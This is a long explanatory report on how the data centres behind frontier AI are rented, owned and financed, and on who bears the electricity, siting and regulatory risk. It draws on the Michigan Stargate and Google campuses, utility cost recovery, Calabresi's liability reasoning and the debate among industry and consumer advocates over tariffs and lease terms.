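# Renting or owning the computing power behind frontier AI: who carries the electricity, siting and regulatory risk

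## Who stands between an AI model and the power grid

Companies that develop large AI models train them and run them for customers on specialised chips in data centres, which are buildings that house computers and their cooling and electrical equipment. Some of these AI companies, such as Google DeepMind, belong to a technology group that owns many data centres. Others rent most of their hardware from cloud companies, some of which rent the buildings from other companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), in which the research group Epoch AI estimates who uses the world's AI chips.

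These private arrangements affect outsiders because the computing needs so much electricity. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the demand of roughly 1.5 million American homes. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Someone has to build the lines, substations and often power plants to meet that demand, and someone has to pay for them over decades. The AI company may have no contract with the utility.

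### One campus, followed back to the power plant

Nearly every kind of party has a role in a data centre of about 1.4 gigawatts in Saline Township, south of Ann Arbor in Michigan. The campus is part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre building programme, and Bridge Michigan describes it as a site for training AI models. Oracle, a software firm that is also one of the largest cloud companies (known as hyperscalers), will supply the computers for OpenAI to use.

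Related Digital, a developer, and Blackstone, an investment firm, are building the campus for Oracle, and in April 2026 they announced that they had secured the money to continue, as Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026) reported. Most of the money in such a project usually comes from lenders: banks, investors who buy bonds backed by the rent, and private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. According to *Financing the AI Buildout*, by the Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), debt on the buildings and power equipment of AI data centres is often 70 to 80 per cent of their value. Lenders who finance that much of a project care a good deal about who has promised to pay the rent.

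DTE Electric, the local utility, signed the power contracts for the campus with Green Chile Ventures LLC, an Oracle subsidiary. Green Chile is therefore the customer of record, the legal entity that owes the utility money. *Michigan regulators sign off on power contracts for $7B Stargate data center* (Tomich, 2025) names OpenAI as a partner in developing the campus, but only DTE and Green Chile are parties to the contracts. If the bill goes unpaid, DTE has a contract claim against Green Chile, and Oracle is between Green Chile and OpenAI.

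DTE belongs to a regional system that the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs. MISO balances supply and demand across many utilities and runs the wholesale market in which they trade power. Under the Saline contracts, DTE will own and operate 1,383 megawatts of energy storage, matched to the data centre's contracted demand. Green Chile will pay for the storage over 15 years and receive whatever it earns in the wholesale market. The state regulator, the Michigan Public Service Commission, describes these terms in a summary of its own decision, *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025).

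The project affects DTE's other customers and the campus's neighbours, who signed none of the contracts. The customers share a power system with the new campus, which will draw about a quarter of the utility's current peak capacity, according to Michigan Public. The neighbours live with the construction, the water use and the loss of farmland. Thousands of Michigan residents commented on the contracts, and the commission answered the comments about bills. It could do little about the others, because Michigan law gives it authority over rates and terms of service but not over where a data centre goes or whether it may be built. In November 2026, one of Oracle's co-chief executives conceded that the industry had mishandled its dealings with the community (Blitchok, 2026, *Data center news*).

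The chain is much shorter about forty kilometres east, where the same utility, DTE, has contracts for a one-gigawatt data centre that Google is planning in Van Buren Township. Google LLC itself owes DTE the minimum payments, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center* (2026). The AI developer, the cloud company and the customer of record all belong to one corporate group.

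Not every data centre buys its power from a utility in this way. The National Law Review lists four other routes. A power producer can sell to the data centre over the grid, either through a reseller or, where the state lets customers choose their supplier, directly. The data centre can sign a purely financial contract that fixes a price while its physical power comes from elsewhere. It can buy from a plant next door and keep its grid connection, or it can operate without the grid. Only the last route removes the grid operator from the chain, and some sites use it just until their grid connection is ready.

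### What a tenant can rent, and what it controls

In an ordinary cloud contract, the AI company buys computing capacity and controls little beyond its own software. The provider chooses the site, buys the chips, owns or leases the building and deals with the utility. When a cloud company sells access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through its own platform, the developer may not even be able to reassign the machines running them to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

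Dedicated capacity is a cloud contract in which the provider sets aside or builds a whole campus for one user. The clearest example is Amazon's Indiana campus, part of its Project Rainier. Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and presumes that Anthropic is the only or main user. Amazon still owns the chips, but the campus's electricity demand depends more on a single customer's fortunes than that of an ordinary cloud region with thousands of customers.

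An AI company can also lease the chips by themselves. Anthropic does this with TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with the chipmaker Broadcom. In October 2026 Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to fund a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which summarises a report in Fortune. The new company is a special-purpose vehicle, meaning it exists to hold one project and its debts. Anthropic decides what the chips do, but it still has to find a building with power for them.

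Leasing a building brings the AI company closer to the grid. The landlord supplies the structure and usually the power connection and cooling, and the tenant installs and runs the computers. Many such leases are triple-net, so the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. This makes the landlord's income nearly fixed and therefore easy to borrow against. Either side may hold the utility account. If the landlord holds it, it will normally pass the bill on, so the tenant pays for the electricity each month but the landlord remains liable to the utility.

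With full ownership, one group has the land, the buildings, the chips and usually the utility account, but firms often own less than that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors own part of some xAI data centres through joint ventures, and will own part of Meta's Hyperion campus in the same way.

A tenant can control a data centre's design without owning the site or holding its utility account. In Milam County, Texas, OpenAI wanted to build its first data centre of its own, and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, wanted to own it. They agreed that SoftBank's company SB Energy would build, own and operate the site, while OpenAI would decide how the chips are grouped, cooled and powered. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* relays this account from The Information. A tenant with that much say over the electrical design has some influence on how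 the site affects the grid.

### Who rents from whom at the end of 2026

The table combines Epoch AI's lists of suppliers, press reports and Anthropic's share prospectus. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, goes through the prospectus deal by deal. The table covers the main relationships, but there are smaller ones, and the companies do not disclose them all.

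| AI company | Rents computing or chips from | Gets buildings from | Owns, and rents out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Nscale, Lambda, Fluidstack; chips on lease through Broadcom | Its cloud suppliers; TeraWulf and Hut 8 | Very little hardware |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Its cloud suppliers; SB Energy | Very little hardware; a stake in SB Energy |
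| Google | SpaceX, on top of its own fleet | Mostly itself | A very large fleet; rents to Anthropic |
| Meta | Mostly uses its own fleet | Mostly itself; a joint venture at Hyperion | A very large fleet |
| SpaceX/xAI | Mostly uses its own fleet | Itself, with some joint ventures | Its own fleet; rents to Anthropic and Google |

CoreWeave, Nscale, Lambda and Fluidstack are neoclouds, smaller providers that specialise in renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, by Epoch AI's count. TeraWulf and Hut 8 used to mine cryptocurrency and have land and power connections from that business.

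Google is both a supplier and a customer. It supplies Anthropic, buys from SpaceX, and will be the utility's customer in Van Buren Township. Oracle's position is similar. It supplies OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, from buildings that the developer Crusoe built on a campus owned by another firm, Lancium. A single tenant can also hold several kinds of contract. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, uses other companies' filings to identify Anthropic as a cloud customer of SpaceX, as TeraWulf's tenant at a Kentucky campus of roughly 401 megawatts, and as the lessee of chips owned by a financing vehicle.

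"Owner" and "tenant" therefore describe a firm's position at a given site. A rule that puts a duty on owners would apply to Google in Michigan but not where it rents from SpaceX.

### Why the labs rent

Hyperscalers stand between AI developers and the power grid largely because of their credit. Van Nieuwerburgh observes that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Oracle have investment-grade ratings, so lenders readily fund a building that one of them has agreed to lease for many years. In March 2026 he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not have supported financing on that scale alone. By contracting with hyperscalers, they were in effect paying to use the hyperscalers' balance sheets.

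OpenAI's experience in 2025 closely fits this pattern. Its staff scouted sites across the United States for campuses of 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts. The company found that it would pay a significant premium to borrow by itself, and that lenders offered materially better terms if a firm like Oracle signed the lease. Tom's Hardware takes this account from The Information, which relied on anonymous sources. The account is good evidence of the pattern but weaker evidence of the size of the premium.

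Part of Van Nieuwerburgh's description no longer applies to Anthropic. By the autumn, the company's bonds had a BB+ rating, one notch below investment grade, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The argument holds in a weaker form, because Broadcom has still had to promise lenders that it will cover part of any shortfall on the chips Anthropic leases.

The second reason, scarce capital, has also weakened. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the buildings, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for the computing equipment. A gigawatt would cost five times as much. A young company could not have paid that in 2023, when Anthropic took investment from Amazon and Google and spent much of it on their cloud services. By June 2026 Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments,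 enough to build some capacity outright but not all it wanted, since its commitments are several times that amount.

Speed probably matters most now, because securing grid capacity and permits can take several years. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* that Amazon and Microsoft have a backlog of customers, while neoclouds and former crypto miners already have land and power and can bring computers online sooner. Renting from them in effect lets an AI company use power they have already secured instead of waiting for its own. Anthropic at first wanted larger sites but has since become open to ones as small as 50 megawatts, supplemented with batteries and natural gas.

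Renting can also mean depending on competitors. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported that Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its computing while building rival models, and that the company is moving towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly.

### How a utility gets its money back

Most American households buy electricity delivered by a company that has no competitor for the wires. In exchange for the monopoly, a state commission sets its prices, and it does so by working backwards from costs. The commission adds up what the utility needs in a year:

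revenue needed = running costs + taxes + depreciation + (allowed return × investment not yet paid off)

Depreciation is the share of past investment that the utility recovers that year, and the return pays its shareholders and lenders. The commission then divides the total among customer classes (households, shops, factories, very large users) and sets rates that should raise that amount.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for a data centre, recovers it over 40 years and earns 7 per cent on the outstanding balance. In the first year it needs $25 million for depreciation and $70 million for its return, or $95 million in all. If the data centre's bills cover this, other customers pay nothing extra. If the data centre closes, the utility still needs the $95 million, which comes to $47.50 that year for each of its two million other customers.

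A commission can prevent this by refusing to let the utility recover spending it judges imprudent. Shareholders then take the loss, though refusal is harder when the commission approved the project beforehand. A commission can also set conditions in advance, as the Michigan Public Service Commission did when it required DTE to bear any cost of serving the Saline campus that it cannot recover from Green Chile. Without such a condition, the shortfall tends to end up in everyone's rates, as Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel argued in *AG Nessel intervenes in DTE data center case* (2025).

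A new user can also benefit other customers. If it covers the costs it adds and contributes to the fixed costs of the existing system, everyone else's share of those fixed costs shrinks. DTE calculated the net benefit of the Saline contracts to its other customers at about $300 million. Nessel objected that outsiders could not check this figure, because much of the contracts' text was redacted and the commission had approved them without a contested hearing, in which other parties could have demanded documents and called witnesses.

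When a data centre needs new transmission lines, the transmission company typically pays for them up front and recovers the money through its charges. The developer may have to post security, but it usually gets that back once the power is switched on, according to *Megawatts to Megabytes* (2025), an industry guide by the law firm Orrick. After that, unless the contract provides otherwise, recovering the cost depends on the customer staying and using power for decades.

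### Five ways the grid can go wrong for somebody

The rest of the subject turns on five grid-facing risks.

- Late power means that the connection or the supply arrives after the buildings or chips could have used it. OpenAI walked away from an expansion in Abilene partly, by one account, because power there was about a year off and Nvidia would have released a newer generation of chips by then, as Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reported. The delay can also run the other way, with a power plant finished and no data centre ready to buy from it.
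- Upgrade costs are the price of the substations and lines that a new site needs. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to pay all of them for its own data centres, but it was still working out what to do about capacity that it leases in existing ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.
- Higher prices follow when new demand outruns supply in a shared wholesale market. A household can pay more for electricity because of a campus in another utility's territory.
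- Stranded cost is money that a utility has spent on a customer who never pays it back. Nessel's appeal against the Saline approval names the ways it could happen there: the data centre buys less power than forecast, leaves early or [goes bankrupt](#), as CBS News' *Michigan AG Nessel appeals approval of DTE's Saline data center contracts* reported.
- Siting or permit failure means that a public authority refuses the land use, the permit or the connection, or withdraws it. Amsterdam temporarily banned new data centres in 2019, and Dublin has had a de facto moratorium on connecting them.

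Approval from one authority gives a project little protection against another. Michigan's utility regulator approved Google's power contracts for Van Buren Township on 1 October 2026. By the end of November, Wayne County had halted work at the site.

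## Four views of who should answer for the grid risk

People disagree about who should bear the loss when a power line goes unused or a permit falls through. Some would hold the owner-operator responsible because it runs the site. Others would also hold the AI company whose models run there responsible. The data-centre industry argues that ownership hardly matters as long as whoever connects to the grid signs a contract that covers the costs. Consumer advocates answer that these contracts leave out some costs, which fall on households and neighbours.

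### The owner-operator made the decisions

An owner-operator picks the town, the power source and the construction schedule, often before it knows who its tenants will be, and it stays when a tenant leaves. Elon Musk's xAI opened the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and at first ran it on more than 30 gas turbines (Wittenberg 2026, *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center*). Anthropic took over all its computing capacity in May 2026. If only the current tenant had to answer for the grid risk, Anthropic would be responsible for a power supply that xAI set up two years earlier, and xAI would stop being responsible as soon as it found a tenant.

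The NAACP (2026), an American civil-rights organisation, sued the operator over the turbines at Colossus 2, xAI's second site in the area. The defendants are xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech. Lawyers choose defendants partly by what the law allows, so the lawsuit is only weak evidence that the NAACP thinks a tenant bears no responsibility.

A more general argument for putting responsibility on the party in control comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) was about things like car crashes, not power grids. According to Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, the core of the argument is that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The law should therefore hold liable the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider".

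Suppose a new campus will force a utility to spend $200 million on lines. The owner could avoid this for $40 million by building near a substation with spare capacity. The tenant could avoid it for $90 million by moving its work elsewhere on the few days when the grid is full. The utility's other customers could avoid it for $150 million by cutting their own use, if anyone could organise them. An owner liable for the $200 million will spend the $40 million, the cheapest of the three options. If the other customers have to pay for the lines instead, the owner has no reason to look for a better site, and the utility builds them.

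Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, list two further costs in Calabresi's scheme, the cost of spreading risk and the cost of administering the system. Making owners answer for the risk keeps both low, because an owner can spread a loss over many tenants and years of rent, and a regulator can usually find out who owns a building. Making customers answer would be harder to administer, because an ordinary cloud region has thousands of them and somebody would have to work out each one's share.

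But Calabresi's reasoning makes the owner answerable only where the owner has control. Once the campus in the example is running, it is too late to choose another site, and the tenant becomes the cheapest avoider. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, would hold liable the party best placed to compare the cost of a harm with the cost of preventing it and to act on that comparison. For the electrical design of the Milam County campus in Texas, that party is probably the tenant, OpenAI.

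Posner, who admires the book, objects that Calabresi condemned the existing negligence system without studying how it worked. He also doubts Calabresi's claim that workers' compensation, which replaced the fault system for workplace injuries, reduced those injuries. Posner thinks it may have increased them by making workers less careful. A tenant whose landlord is liable for everything could become similarly careless about how much power it requests. Liability also deters only owners with something to lose, and a special-purpose vehicle with one building and a large debt can go bankrupt before it pays.

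### The AI company's work uses the power

People who think the AI company should also answer for the grid risk can start from a utility principle called cost causation. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) explains that under this principle, the price a customer pays should match the utility's costs of serving that customer or a group of similar ones. One way to apply it is to ask whether the utility would have incurred a cost without the customer. When Virginia's largest utility applied in 2024 to build a $23 million project for a data centre, the regulator's staff found that probably nobody would need the project yet without the data centre's request.

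Utilities apply cost causation to their own customers, and they may have no dealings with anyone further up the chain. But the same principle can be extended to the AI company by asking whether the landlord would have built the campus without its order. The answer is probably no for a campus that Amazon set aside for Anthropic, as it appears to have done in Indiana. In a cloud region with thousands of customers, no single tenant makes that much difference.

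Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning. *Covering electricity price increases* says that AI companies should not leave American ratepayers "to pick up the tab". Anthropic's own commitments are firm only for data centres that partners develop for its workloads, and not yet for capacity it leases in existing ones.

That distinction follows from cost causation, since an existing data centre was drawing power before the new tenant came. But a tenant can cause construction at a site it never uses. If Anthropic fills a building, its previous users have to find machines elsewhere, and in a market this short of capacity that probably means a new building with a new connection.

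Supply-chain responsibility supports the same conclusion without depending on who caused the problem. A clothing company that buys from a dangerous factory did not design the building, but many people think it should still ask about the fire exits, because it can choose its suppliers and its money keeps the factory going. The newsletter Climate Insiders makes this case about Memphis. It distinguishes Colossus 1, which had permits for its turbines by the time Anthropic arrived, from Colossus 2, the subject of the lawsuit. But it argues that this distinction does not absolve Anthropic, whose rent still went to the same operator and supported the same way of building.

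Cost causation partly excuses a tenant that arrives after the building and its power supply are in place, but supply-chain responsibility does not, because the tenant knew about them when it signed.

Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) shows how a tenant's share of emissions can be estimated. The group began with Anthropic's contracts for 15 gigawatts of computing and could tie between 5.9 and 9.6 gigawatts to particular sites. It then worked out which power plants would probably meet the extra demand at each site, including on-site gas turbines and grid plants that would run more as a result. It gave Anthropic no credit for wind and solar farms already on the grid, because they would have run anyway. It estimated that gas would supply about 87 per cent of the company's power in 2028 and coal 11 per cent, and that emissions would be between 17 and 38 million tonnes of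 carbon dioxide equivalent.

The method is a reasonable way to estimate what difference a new tenant makes to emissions. But the group compares the result with the emissions that Google, Microsoft and Meta report, which those companies calculate from the average mix of the grids they use. Extra demand from any new customer will usually look dirtier than an average, so the comparison makes Anthropic look worse than a like-for-like one would. The method also doesn't settle whether the landlord should count the same tonnes, so they could be counted twice or not at all.

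Posner thinks it is not worth asking, as Calabresi did, whether accidents are "a cost of driving" or a cost of something else. He asks whether the law should leave the loss where it fell or shift it to someone else. On that view, calling a substation "a cost of AI" doesn't settle who should pay for it, and one still has to ask whether the AI company would behave differently if it paid.

### Whoever connects should pay, whoever owns the building

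The Data Center Coalition, the industry's US trade association, represents 38 owners and operators of data centres as well as companies that lease large amounts of space in them. In its comments on Pennsylvania's model tariff for large electricity users, the coalition argues for rules based on the size of a customer's connection and its effect on the grid. Pennsylvania's regulator proposed applying the tariff to any customer of 50 megawatts or more, or 100 megawatts across related sites. The coalition supports this because it does not single out data centres, and a factory that needs the same substation costs the utility the same amount.

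The coalition agrees that a customer who makes a utility build something should expect to sign a contract lasting several years, pay a minimum bill even when it uses less, and pay a charge if it leaves early. Under such terms it matters little who owns the building, because somebody is under contract to cover what the utility spends. The coalition also wants customers to be able to transfer their agreements to tenants, lenders or successors, without the utility unreasonably withholding consent.

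The coalition has two main conditions. First, regulators should not set every protection at its strictest at once, since a long contract, a high minimum bill and a large deposit can cover the same loss three times. Second, utilities should accept obligations in return. The coalition wants remedies such as bill credits when a utility is late for reasons within its control, and it thinks minimum payments should start only when the power is available.

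*Balancing Risk and Growth* (2025), by the energy consultancy E3, makes a fuller argument about risk. The Data Center Coalition paid for the paper and reviewed it before publication, though E3 states that the conclusions are its own. E3 argues that utilities confuse perceived risk with actual risk, remembering a few speculative projects that collapsed and then demanding the same security from a data centre backed by a Fortune 100 company. It wants utilities to look at the sponsor's finances, the signed contracts and construction progress. It would accept a guarantee from the tenant as one form of security, which would let the AI company guarantee payment of a bill in the landlord's name.

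The economic part of the argument is that a large new customer can shrink everyone else's share of the fixed costs. It helps if that customer has a high load factor, meaning that its average use is close to its peak use. E3 puts the load factor of data centres at about 80 per cent, citing a trade-press report on one Californian utility.

If a utility has fixed costs of $1.2 billion a year, sells 20 million megawatt-hours a year and charges everyone the same average price, that price includes $60 of fixed costs per megawatt-hour. A one-gigawatt data centre with a load factor of 80 per cent would add about 7 million megawatt-hours to annual sales.

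- If serving the data centre adds $300 million a year to the fixed costs, the average falls to about $56 and the other customers save about $89 million.
- If serving it adds $600 million, the average rises to about $67 and the other customers pay about $133 million more.

Others gain if the data centre costs less than $420 million to serve and lose if it costs more. If the load factor were 40 per cent, the data centre would need the same lines but buy half as much power, and the threshold would fall to $210 million.

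A dedicated tariff is meant to keep other customers' bills from rising. If the utility charges the data centre the full $600 million, everyone else still pays $60. A committee paper for the California State Assembly likewise states that bills fall only when new users cover the full long-term cost of serving them. E3's later paper, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), also states that the effect on customers depends on how utilities divide the costs. It counts at least 38 new tariffs for large users since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026.

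Some people in property and policy hold this position without sharing the industry's interest in low deposits. Suhail Tayeb, who teaches at New York University's real-estate institute, argued in Commercial Observer's *Data Centers Need to Adopt a Baseline on Electricity Costs* that a data centre that raises household bills is "a failed project structure". He wants separate rates, minimum payments and money up front for grid upgrades, partly because residents whose bills go up tend to stop the next project. An article in American Affairs goes further and proposes that data centres bid for grid access, with the cost of serving them as the minimum bid. Anything they paid above that could be spent on the grid.

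E3's arithmetic about fixed costs is sound, regardless of who funded the study. Its judgement that the risk is smaller than utilities think is weaker, because it relies on data centres being steady and creditworthy customers once they are running. Much of the danger comes before that, when the utility has started building and the customer has not, or years later, when the customer wants to leave. Who is behind the customer of record also still matters a good deal under the industry's position, because the coalition would let customers with strong finances post less security and accepts that a thinly funded shell company may have to post more.

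### Households and neighbours pay for what is left out

Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe, of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings on data-centre electricity rates and doubt that the contracts protect other customers. They argue that because a utility earns a return on what it builds, it values customers that need a lot of new equipment. Several utilities may compete for the same data centre, which gives each a reason to offer a low price. If that price is below cost, the utility can ask its regulator to let it recover the difference from households, who cannot switch to another utility.

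They support this with a case about Duke Energy that did not involve a data centre. Duke gave one large customer a discount worth $325 million to keep it from switching to a cheaper rival, and internal documents showed that Duke planned to recover the money from other customers. The documents came out only because the rival sued.

Regulators ought to prevent this, but Martin and Peskoe found that regulators often approve special contracts (individual deals between a utility and one large customer) in short orders with little analysis. Few other parties take part, since the contracts are usually confidential and the effect on any one household is small and indirect. The staff who might object are short of time. Regulators also hesitate to block a project that the governor has already announced.

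Even a regulator with plenty of time would have trouble with the calculation, because a utility's system serves everyone at once and experts disagree about how to divide its cost. Martin and Peskoe describe cost causation as a flexible standard that each party interprets in its own favour. Kury (2026), in *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay*, similarly argues that it is not clear how anyone will calculate the fair share that the big technology companies have promised to pay.

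Some costs fall outside the contract. The grid operator PJM, which covers much of the eastern United States, spreads half the cost of some new transmission lines among its member utilities according to their share of demand. AEP Ohio, a utility in that region, proposed to make data centres pay for most of the capacity they reserve, which would protect its own customers. Neighbouring utilities protested that if AEP built lines for data centres that never came, their customers would still pay part of the cost, because AEP's share of demand would not grow.

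Neighbours are in an even weaker position. Households can at least take part in a rate case through a consumer advocate, but noise and turbine exhaust don't appear on electricity bills, and a tariff cannot compensate people for them.

Consumer organisations therefore ask for more than a good contract. Consumer Reports (2026) wants utilities to publish their agreements with data centres, the projected costs and the effects on bills. AI Now Institute's *Cost-Causation* calls for data centres to pay the full cost of building and powering them. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the security deposits proposed by the Illinois utility ComEd a "half-measure". A deposit helps if a data centre goes out of business, but all customers still share the ordinary costs of serving it.

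The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel is the state agency that represents residential customers. Its director, Maureen Willis, testified to state legislators about data centres in May (Willis 2026, *Testimony Regarding Ohio Consumer Impacts of Data Center Growth*). In 2024 the office had objected to a contract under which the utility AES would put some upgrade costs into everybody's transmission rates and rely on a separate tariff to recover them from the data centre. It called the wording meant to protect other customers "unacceptably ambiguous". The federal regulator approved the contract anyway and told the office that it could raise the matter later, when someone proposed to shift the costs.

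Much of this is evidence that outsiders cannot check the contracts, not that households are subsidising data centres. Martin and Peskoe admit that a data centre with a secret contract could even be overpaying, though they think it unlikely. Their strongest examples do not depend on secrecy. In the Virginia case, residential customers would have paid about half of the $23 million under the utility's published rates.

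### Where the views fit together

Most of these positions are compatible. An owner can answer to the neighbours for its turbines while its tenant guarantees the electricity bill, the utility charges a separate rate, and the regulator publishes the contract. Martin and Peskoe want regulators to stop approving special contracts and to put new data centres on standard tariffs, which is close to what Tayeb proposes. They add that tariffs are "not a talisman", because a utility can divide costs wrongly in a tariff too. Brookings' *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* treats separate tariffs and payment for unused power as the core protections.

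These views differ on the specific rules. The Data Center Coalition wants the same terms for every large customer, while Martin and Peskoe suggest that states put large data centres in a separate class to make their costs visible. The coalition wants cuts in power use at peak times to be voluntary, but Martin and Peskoe would let regulators refuse service to data centres that won't make them. They also see a simpler option, in which a data centre builds its own power supply and stays off the utility's network entirely. That would protect other customers' bills but could put more gas turbines near local residents.

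The utility's shareholders could also pay. Amazon told regulators in Indiana that a utility there wanted data centres to carry nearly all the risk of new power plants while the utility kept the profits, and that the utility ought to share the risk. Michigan's regulator left part of that risk with DTE in the Saline case. Amazon's argument obviously serves its own interest, but it is fair, since the utility chooses to build and earns a return for doing so.

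### Five questions

The views part on five questions.

1. Late power. If the grid connection is a year late, does the landlord lose the rent, or does the tenant pay for a building it cannot use? Those who would hold the owner responsible can point out that it chose the site and promised the date. The coalition would put some of the loss on the utility. An AI company may still lose a year of computing, whatever the contract entitles it to.

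2. Exit. Tenants can leave and transmission lines cannot. The industry's answer is a charge for leaving early, less whatever the utility can earn by selling the capacity to someone else. That works if there is another customer and if the departing one can pay, and consumer advocates worry about a slump in which neither is true. The question then is who has promised to pay when the customer of record has nothing left.

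3. Tariffs. A tariff binds the customer of record, which may not be the company with the demand or the money. For the industry this is a matter of adequate security, while those who want the AI company to answer see a missing party. There is a dispute about strictness as well. In Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI*, the complaint is that AEP Ohio's tariff favours existing customers too much and has discouraged investment. AEP has since cut its forecast of data-centre demand from about 30 gigawatts to about 13. Critics see inflated forecasts behind the strict terms, but the drop could equally mean that the terms scared off projects that were never serious.

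4. Prices. A contract between one utility and one customer does not normally cover the higher prices that the new demand causes across a region. Anthropic has promised to estimate and cover the effect of its own data centres, and several large technology companies signed a broader pledge at the White House in March 2026, which advocates described to Grist as "unenforceable". A voluntary promise leaves open who would pay if the companies did not, and how anyone would work out the amount.

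5. Legal reach. Permits and lawsuits usually start with whoever built or runs the equipment, which suits people who think that the owner should answer. An AI company can rent a site without applying for any of its permits. Whether a court or a regulator can do anything to such a tenant, beyond shutting down the machines it rents, depends on the particular law and on how much control the tenant has.

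## Does renting protect an AI company when the power is late?

Renting protects an AI company from most of the cost of a late power connection if the company pays only for computing its supplier has delivered. Several of Anthropic's newer contracts work this way. The protection is weaker if the company has also promised to spend a minimum amount with a cloud provider. It can disappear if the company leases buildings and chips itself, because the rent may start before the electricity does. Even a good contract usually only spares the company from paying for the missing computers, and it still has to manage without them.

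### How contracts divide the delay

Whether renting protects the company depends mostly on when payment starts. Cloud providers generally bill for machines once customers can use them, so a late substation delays the bill as well as the computers. Building leases vary more. Rent can start when the power comes on, when the building is ready for the tenant's equipment, or on a fixed date regardless of either. The promise of power may also be weaker than it looks. According to the National Law Review, an agreement that service is "expected" by some date is different from an unconditional commitment to supply a stated capacity by then.

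Large cloud contracts often include a take-or-pay minimum as well. It protects the provider if the customer's business shrinks, but it can also affect who pays for the provider's own delays. Suppose an AI company promises to spend $10 billion a year, and a late power connection leaves the provider with only $8 billion of computing to sell it. If the minimum falls to match, the company pays $8 billion. If it doesn't, the company pays $10 billion, and for the last $2 billion it gets either nothing or a substitute it wants less, such as older chips in another region. A company with good lawyers would probably refuse to pay for nothing but might well accept substitutes.

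Some tenants are also asking developers to pay a charge for each day that the power or the building is late, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Tenants Seek Daily Penalties for Late Power, Facility Delivery* (2026), though these terms are not confirmed. Lawyers call a sum fixed in advance like this "liquidated damages". A developer who agreed to it would want a matching claim against the utility, which is roughly what the Data Center Coalition is asking regulators for.

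A force majeure clause may excuse either side from a duty while events outside its control prevent it from performing. Under such a clause, a developer might owe no daily charge if a storm wrecks the substation. Whether a slow utility or a refused permit also counts depends on the wording. A party that promised to obtain the power will find it harder to argue that the lack of power was outside its control.

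If the power is late, the tenant may want to end the lease altogether, but bond investors who are not party to the lease resist this. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing from a law firm that works for developers, lenders and bond investors, explains why. Investors who buy a data-centre bond expect the rent to repay them, so in substance they are lending against the lease. If late power lets the tenant leave, or stop paying until the power arrives, the bond has no dependable income. The firm thinks a tenant should be able to terminate, if at all, only when the landlord is in serious default or force majeure has lasted a long time. Even then, the tenant should be able to give up only the affected part of the campus, and should pay a fee that covers the outstanding debt.

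Clifford Chance also describes a way to compensate tenants without alarming lenders. The tenant pays its full rent, and the landlord pays its lenders first, then the tenant's credit, then its shareholders. If the rent is $100 million, the debt payment is $75 million and the tenant is due a $40 million credit for missing power, the tenant gets back $25 million and has to wait for the other $15 million. A tenant can insist on better terms, but the developer will then borrow at a higher rate and probably add the difference to the rent.

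### What six months cost at one campus

Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus, with $2.6 billion of buildings and power infrastructure and $5.6 billion of computing equipment, shows how much money is at stake. For the cost of money, Van Nieuwerburgh gives a recent market price: the bonds that financed Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana yielded 6.58 per cent a year. The cost of carrying an unfinished campus is then

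interest during the delay = money already spent × 6.58% × length of the delay in years

- If the owner has paid only for the buildings and power equipment, a six-month delay costs $2.6 billion × 0.0658 × 0.5, or about $86 million.
- If the owner has paid for the chips as well, it costs $8.2 billion × 0.0658 × 0.5, or about $270 million.

The chips account for $184 million of the larger figure, so the cheapest precaution is to delay their delivery until the power is nearly ready. That isn't always possible, because buyers order chips long in advance and suppliers have other customers waiting.

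The calculation treats all the money as borrowed, at a rate that lenders offered largely because of Meta's credit. At 9 per cent the larger figure would be $369 million. The calculation also ignores ageing, which probably matters more than interest. If chips are useful for five years, six months in a building without power uses up a tenth of their life, or $560 million of a $5.6 billion purchase. A landlord would have to pay about $1.5 million for each day of delay to cover the interest alone, and about $4.5 million to cover the ageing too.

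The party that bears the interest depends on what the AI company has rented.

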